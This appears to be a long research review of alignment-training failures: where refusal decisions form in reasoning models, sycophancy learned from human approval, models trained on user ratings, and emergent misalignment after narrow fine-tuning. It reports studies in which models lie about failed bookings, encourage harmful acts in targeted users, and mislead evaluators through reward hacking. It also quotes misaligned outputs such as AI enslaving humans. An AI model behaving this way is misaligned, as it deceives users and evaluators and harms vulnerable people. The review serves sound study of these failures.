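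The researchers took 32 requests for which the outcome depended heavily on the model's reasoning, and restarted the model from successive sentences of that reasoning. In a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. Of two openings with almost the same meaning, one could lead to refusal every time and the other to compliance nearly every time. This is the same shallow alignment, but in the reasoning instead of the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually. Because the researchers selected requests for which the reasoning mattered most, the results do not show how often a single sentence determines the outcome in normal use.

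A reasoning model can also lose its intention to refuse near the end of its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked this intention through the chain of reasoning with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In several models with partial safety training, the intention dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. A safeguard that protected only the opening of the reasoning would miss this drop.

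## Flattery and persuasive errors learned from human approval

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that flatter or mislead them. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Learned persuasion occurs when training makes a model better at convincing its evaluators without making it better at the task. A model can do this without flattering anyone, by convincing people of a wrong answer on a subject they had no opinion about. Both failures resemble over-optimisation of a reward model, but the weakness is in human judgement, so a developer who reads the answers may miss the problem too.

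### Politeness, agreement and flattery

Sycophancy differs from politeness because it concerns an answer's content rather than its tone. A model can gently advise a user against a bad plan, or endorse the plan in flat, technical language. Agreement is not always sycophantic either, because a model should correct a mistake when a user points it out. SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues, therefore counts the cases where a model under pressure abandons a right answer, which is clearly an error, separately from those where it abandons a wrong one.

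Personal advice has no standard correct answers, so researchers compare a model's advice with what people would say. A model can flatter users even by contradicting them, as when a user worries that they did something wrong and the model gives the reply they hoped for, that they did what was right for them. Researchers at Stanford call this kind of affirmation social sycophancy.

Anthropic researchers were the first to measure sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues (2022) generated tests automatically and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues (2023) then found sycophancy in the free-form answers of five AI assistants. University researchers have since studied how sycophancy affects users, what happens when models train on users' own ratings, and which training stage introduces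 it.

### The argument from approval

The usual explanation for flattery is that people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference, and optimisation amplifies it. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a frank answer and a flattering one, and the reward model scores the flattering one 0.2 points higher. Training with β = 0.1 would then raise the chance of flattery from 50% to 88%, according to the exact solution to the RLHF objective.

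The best evidence that people prefer agreement comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues at Stanford. They first tested how often 11 models, most of them from GPT-4o's generation, endorsed users' past or planned actions. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In another set of prompts, they endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a ratio to zero would be meaningless.

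The group then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how affirming replies changed participants' ratings relative to disapproving ones.

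| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to ask the same source again. A warm tone did not significantly affect their judgements about the conflict, which supports treating politeness and sycophancy separately. Telling participants that a person had written the advice made no difference either. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

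The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments cannot separate the harm done by flattery from the benefit of hearing criticism. The funding statement lists only Cheng's NSF graduate fellowship, so the federal support that Stanford announced went to a doctoral student. The statement does not show who paid the participants.

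These results support the first premise for users judging advice about their own lives. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they may have less reason to reward flattery. But Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had a similar bias.

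The preference data support the same conclusion. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly the models' training data activated it. For all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data activated it more strongly on average than the rejected ones. There is thus reasonable evidence for the first two premises, but much less for the third.

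### Which training stage makes models sycophantic

Yang's group at Duke and Yale tested the same three models after each main stage of training. The preference training stage used DPO or a related method. The SycEval test measured how often the models abandoned correct answers about mathematics and medicine. The opinion test, based on work by Perez and colleagues, measured agreement with users' views on politics, philosophy and language research, with 50% as the neutral score. A third test, ELEPHANT, measured social sycophancy in advice.

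| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
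| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Social sycophancy had already risen 27 to 35 points by the end of SFT. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not depend on anyone's approval.

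Preference training may still have contributed indirectly. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of the SFT examples, so the small models may have copied flattery those models had learned from human approval. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They also argue that SFT matters more because it used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. That comparison is weak evidence, since preference training acts on the difference between two answers and can change behaviour with far less data.

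Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. Counting changed answers mixes up how much a user's claim influences a model with how firmly the model held its answer. The group, based at Harvard Medical School and the New Jersey Institute of Technology, separated the two with a measure called push:

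push = log(p₀(a) / p₀(b)) − log(p(a) / p(b))

Here a is the model's own answer, b is the one the user suggests, and p₀ and p are their probabilities before and after the suggestion. The model can switch to b only if the push is at least as large as a's original lead, log(p₀(a) / p₀(b)). Suppose the push is 2.5. If the model originally gave a and b probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, a's lead was 2.1, so b overtakes it. If the model gave them 0.98 and 0.01, a's lead was 4.6, so the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion influenced it just as much.

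The group applied this to 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than one from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every version with later training gave way more often than its base model. When the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as doubtful ones, which suggests they were complying with the user rather than reconsidering the question.

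This seems to contradict the SycEval results, in which base models gave way most, but the tests applied different kinds of pressure. Yang's group used objections that escalated to detailed arguments and citations, while Yao's group used a plain objection with no reasons. Other research is also divided. Yao's group reports that Perez and colleagues found RLHF neither increased nor reduced large models' agreement with users' opinions, whereas Blank and colleagues (2026) found that yielding to challenges grows mainly during preference training. Optimising for approval therefore amplifies some kinds of sycophancy in some models, but it is not the only source and often not the main one.

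### Training on users' ratings

Chatbot companies also receive free ratings from their users, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. The group, based mainly at Berkeley and the MATS programme, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The training method, KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, not a pair of answers to compare.

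Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged simulated therapy clients who wanted to use drugs or commit violence to do so. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The simulated users could not see the error and gave lower ratings when the model admitted it.

The group then made only a small share of the therapy clients reward harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those clients and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this because tailored advice earns more approval. If 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% approve only of encouragement, giving everyone sound advice earns 98% approval, while tailoring the advice earns 100%. That raises the average by only two points, so a developer watching it would see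 little change.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference either, because their questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Even when ordinary safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task, lies about successful bookings gave way to subtler attempts to discourage users from booking.

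Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users, so it cannot show how many real people would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to produce the behaviour.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI reported a related problem in a product with about 500 million weekly users. It had finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

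The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

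OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model could launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. A pre-release trial that measures what users like can't reliably detect a model that has learned to please them. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

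### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. For one task, they trained Llama-2-7B to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For another task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model by rewarding it for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests.

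The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
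| Questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely improved. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The coding model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of an imperfect reward, the models became more accurate and misled people much less, so RLHF itself was not the cause.

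Chandna and colleagues dispute that the faulty rewards were typical of RLHF. The reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The language model received about the first 480 tokens of passages that averaged 5,000, which left out necessary information for 86% to 88% of the questions. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. When they supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

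Their further claim that the missing text fully explains the original reward hacking is less well supported. When they cut the passages again while keeping the newer model and their other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but the reward hacking did not return, so something besides the missing text must have contributed. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

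*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* is a version of the critique that includes a response from the original researchers. They argue that training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators who lack time to check it. The second explanation is only partly convincing, because the people in their study had the passage.

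The critics dispute that normal RLHF would produce models like these, but not that the trained models fooled people. The programming result is stronger than the reading result. Its inputs were truncated in about a third of cases, but even the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. The reading result mainly shows what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

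### Reducing sycophancy

Approval-based training can also make models less sycophantic. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, preference training lowered the rate at which SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 abandoned right answers by more than five points each. OpenAI's main reward signal also restrained sycophancy before the April update. Other researchers have reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples, or by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Changing a model's internal activity while it answers may help too. When Yang's group pushed against the sycophancy direction in OLMo 3, the model's sycophancy score on 20 prompts fell from 27 to 16 out of 100, with little loss of coherence. The falls in the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

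Developers can therefore counteract the tendency of approval-based training to produce sycophancy. They can change the SFT examples, choose raters with no stake in the answer, or add a reward for accuracy. Each option depends on measuring the right kind of sycophancy, because OLMo 3's final stage of training slightly reduced its social sycophancy but greatly increased its agreement with users' opinions.

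Developers have not eliminated the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports tests of 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. When people were leaning towards one choice, every model gave more considerations for it than against it. Newer models were, on average, about as sycophantic as older ones. However, a person's first inclination is often sensible, so a good adviser might also give more reasons for it than against it. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for judging how much of their agreement is unwarranted.

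## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow, flawed task. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may recommend crimes to people who asked about something else. This differs from the loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning, because the user has not asked for anything harmful. Emergent misalignment is a failure of alignment training because the model behaved well beforehand, and a few thousand examples on one subject changed its behaviour on many others.

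### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extends the team's preprint of February 2025. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. Each example answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

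The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment with human values and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some of the misaligned answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans.

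Two control datasets did not produce the effect: secure code, and the same insecure code given to users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models still refused most such requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the implied intent of the answers matters more than their content, since adding a flaw to a program implies ill will when the user has not asked for it or been told about it.

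The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and was close to zero in weaker models such as GPT-3.5. Training on data other than code also produced misalignment. The team instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers, then trained GPT-4o on the lists without the instructions. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions formatted like the training examples.

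The nine authors came from two non-profit groups (Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk), five universities and the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the universities are public, so public salaries probably supported some of the work.

### Tests on open-weight models

Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. They then fine-tuned its base version, which had received no alignment training. That version answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in the code of a small web application. It often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but rarely after training on secure code. Insecure code and misaligned answers were sometimes hard to tell apart, since a pop-up inviting the user to join a cult, for example, is both.

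The broadest test with insecure code gave a more mixed result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), working at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, trained 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated nearly all the training with a second random seed, which changes the chance elements of a run. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, and a Claude model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun.

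The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

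None of the other seven models showed a significant increase in misalignment, although one had only a single run. The effect was consistent in 2 of 12 models. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced it in GPT-4o. Across all 13 models, the effect grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67), but they acknowledge that a few very large models may account for this. Dickson (2025) had earlier tested open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Dickson found uniformly low rates of misalignment and no significant link with size.

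Smaller models are more susceptible to bad advice than to bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training in every field produced broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. Wang and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues (2025), who found a misalignment rate of 40% in a model with only 14 billion parameters after training it on harmful advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study, in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code but gave them about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice.

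Training on bad advice does not always have this effect either. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, each trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice mixed with ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, and the researchers credit the added chat with protecting the others.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested a wider range of data with EMERGE, a benchmark they built at ETH Zürich, a Swiss federal university. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. For each behaviour they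 calculated:

shift = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

Here r₀ is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r₁ is the rate afterwards. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has moved halfway from 20% to 100%.

Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to size. This contradicts the results from Jerusalem less than it seems to, because the largest model in the EMERGE tests had 70 billion parameters and only models above 200 billion had shown a consistent effect from insecure code. Insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the original eight questions in the EMERGE tests. Qwen3.8-27B may also have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

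### How questions, judges and thresholds change the rate

Most studies report only the share of answers that a judge model considers misaligned. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate tracks the overall size of the change in behaviour fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.84 with their average shift), but models with the same rate can differ in which behaviours changed. In 68% of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often in deception. Training on wrong mathematics shifted deception by 0.31 even though it produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

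EMERGE counts compliance with harmful requests as misalignment in four of its eight behaviours, such as giving dangerous instructions. Betley and colleagues treat such compliance as a separate problem. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the test questions alone did not cause the shifts. Some of the shifts may still reflect weaker refusals rather than new malice.

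The single rate also depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. In *Position*, a critique from ETH Zürich, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers under different rules. The table combines two of their results with Betley and colleagues' rates on two sets of questions, as Schreiber and Goldstein report them.

| What differed | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, for GPT-4o trained on insecure code | 6% (48 questions fixed in advance) | 20% (eight selected questions) |
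| Threshold, for a model trained on a legal dataset | 27% (only scores below 30 count) | 42% (a score of 30 also counts) |
| Judge, for a model trained on unpopular tastes in art and music | 3.7% (GPT-4o mini) | 8.0% (GPT-5 mini) |

The threshold matters so much because judges tend to give round numbers. In the legal example, about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30. Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging over the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. This gave 33% under either rule.

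The choice of questions matters just as much. Betley and colleagues picked their eight questions partly because they brought out interesting behaviour. When Schreiber and Goldstein put the same eight to their versions of GPT-4o, the average alignment scores of the insecure and secure versions differed by 32 points on "What is your wish?" but by only 2 points on a question from someone fed up with a husband. The answer format also matters, since asking for answers as Python code raised the misalignment rate in every insecure-code model that Betley and colleagues tested, including some that had at first seemed unaffected.

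Differences between training sets can mislead researchers too. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from GPT-4o, which suggested that the effect was shallow and easy to reverse. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon University trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. This model also recovered quickly, within 40 safe examples, and seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. They tested only one model, so the OpenAI result may still hold for GPT-4o.

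Despite these problems, the effect is real in some large models. Three separate groups, including OpenAI researchers, found it in GPT-4o. In the Jerusalem tests, 7.5% of the insecure version's answers to the original eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure version's. The 7.5% rate is well below the original 20%, but chance or a harsh judge is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two versions. Some smaller models also become misaligned after training on bad advice. The evidence does not support a general rule that training on a narrow, flawed task makes a model broadly misaligned. Rates from studies with different questions or judges are not comparable.

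### A persona learned in pretraining

OpenAI's main contribution was a possible mechanism. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, then added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misalignment.

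The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the group named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. In their account, fine-tuning on flawed examples strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes the examples more probable, and this also strengthens the character's other habits. Reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

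Outsiders could not have run this experiment on GPT-4o, because it required the model's internals and pretraining data. University researchers have since looked for similar features in open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a University of Bonn study, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four such models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening a single feature. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the most influential features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

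In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. He or she had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. Removing that difference throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

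This is good evidence that the model already had something for fine-tuning to strengthen. But the model had been through alignment training, so the experiment cannot show that the persona came from pretraining. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment did not isolate what makes the effect spread. Another of Nadaf's results weakens the argument from implied intent. Giving the insecure code an educational purpose had worked as a control in GPT-4o but failed in this model, where insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

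In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues at the University of Chicago reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close 822 prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data (the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). Models that were only instructed to act as an evil character showed no such pattern. Format mattered here too, because the same content caused about half as much misalignment when the group wrote it as code instead of advice.

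The Chicago group also found that no single internal direction accounts for every case. Removing the direction associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. These findings are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning completely changes a model's character. They are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens several related features that different prompts activate to different degrees.

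### A broad lesson that is easier to learn

A persona does not explain why the model does not limit its bad behaviour to the training subject. If every training example is a medical question, a model that gives bad advice about everything fits the data as well as one that gives bad advice only about medicine. The result depends on which of the two is easier to learn.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that learning to be misaligned in general is a more stable and efficient solution for a model than learning to misbehave only in the field it was fine-tuned on. An earlier report on the project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes producing the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's behaviour in other fields close to the original. The resulting models gave bad medical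 advice but answered general questions normally. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

Changing the learning-rate schedule does not seem to lead to the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules. No schedule gave clearly better broad behaviour for the same training loss. The group, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Meta, tested this on only one model and one dataset.

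Fine-tuning on insecure code may cause misalignment on other subjects partly because insecure code and other harmful answers change a model's parameters in similar ways. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared the parameter changes that different examples would cause. They picked one insecure and one secure coding example at random and checked which one's parameter change was closer to that of the model's own misaligned answers on other subjects. The insecure example was closer 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. Both models were already misaligned, so these figures do not show that the similarity existed before fine-tuning and caused the broader misalignment.

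### Training for too long

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results from training past the point where the model has learned its task. They saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version whose alignment score was not significantly worse than the secure-code version's. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that version had learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. OpenAI does not give customers intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so for that model they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

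"Overtrained" is a strong word for these runs, since each model saw each example only once. The test for a safe stopping point was also lenient, because a small amount of harm might not be statistically significant. Betley and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through training and doubted that early stopping would work. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell, which leaves less room for a safe stopping point.

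All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on bad medical advice became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while preserving 90% of task performance. Some of this misalignment was unavoidable, because their test covers human safety, which reckless medical advice directly concerns. Early stopping is therefore a useful precaution for tasks far removed from questions of harm, but its success with code does not show that overtraining is the general cause of this kind of misalignment.

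### Lost ability mistaken for malice

Fine-tuning on unusual data can damage a model's abilities or weaken its alignment training, and a judge may mistake the result for ill will. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless but odd material. The share of its coherent answers that counted as misaligned was 5.9% after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% after training on harmless answers that mentioned manure or stool samples. Earlier researchers had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately flawed code. Zhang and colleagues likewise found some broad misalignment after training on chemistry answers that users of a question-and-answer site had voted the best, although the worst-rated answers caused more.

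Lost ability cannot explain the larger effects. In the EMERGE tests, Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest average shift, 0.306, but lost only 1.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shift, lost 6.7 points, so its score is harder to interpret. The erosion of alignment training doesn't fully explain the effect either, because Betley and colleagues also produced it in a base model, which had no alignment training. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse as in one that had.

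These explanations matter most when the reported rate is low. If a study finds 5% of answers misaligned and has no comparison with harmless but unusual data, almost any fine-tuning could have produced the result. Matched controls make the GPT-4o result much harder to dismiss, because fine-tuning on secure code trained the model on nearly the same task, and almost none of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned.

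## What limited computing power lets universities study

Control conditions and repeated runs make findings like these more reliable, but each one adds computing time, and universities have much less of it than AI companies. Few university groups can train a large model from scratch, but most can afford to retrain an existing one. Experiments that rely on a company's models or research agents also depend on its prices and terms.

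### What academics have to work with

Researchers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. Access was very uneven. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 high-end GPUs, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four in a desktop computer.

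Some respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41%, the institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. One respondent said this made it hard to fit models with more than 7 billion parameters, which may help explain why so many experiments on alignment training failures use models with 7 or 8 billion.

The survey was small and dates from April 2024, but larger reviews of published papers support its findings. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models typically used four GPUs, and that only papers on pretraining used significantly more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language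 research. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 11.7% reported nine or more. The median set-up was about 14 times as powerful as in 2020, mainly because of newer chips, but still only matched four A100s, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020.

The best-known university papers on alignment training failures used only a few GPUs. Qi and colleagues ran each of their experiments on shallow safety alignment using a single machine with four GPUs. In their work on likelihood displacement, Razin and colleagues used one GPU for a model with 1 billion parameters, two for 2 billion and four for 8 billion.

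Papers tend to understate the computing power used for their research. Hao's group compared 140 papers with survey responses from their first authors. Of those authors, 46% reported using more GPUs than their paper stated, and 15% reported using fewer. Some of the difference may come from experiments that didn't appear in the papers.

### What each kind of work costs

Khandelwal and colleagues report that in 2024 a machine with eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy, or about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The reserved machine therefore costs about $1.86 per GPU-hour. The purchased one costs about $0.57 per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff, if it runs constantly for five years.

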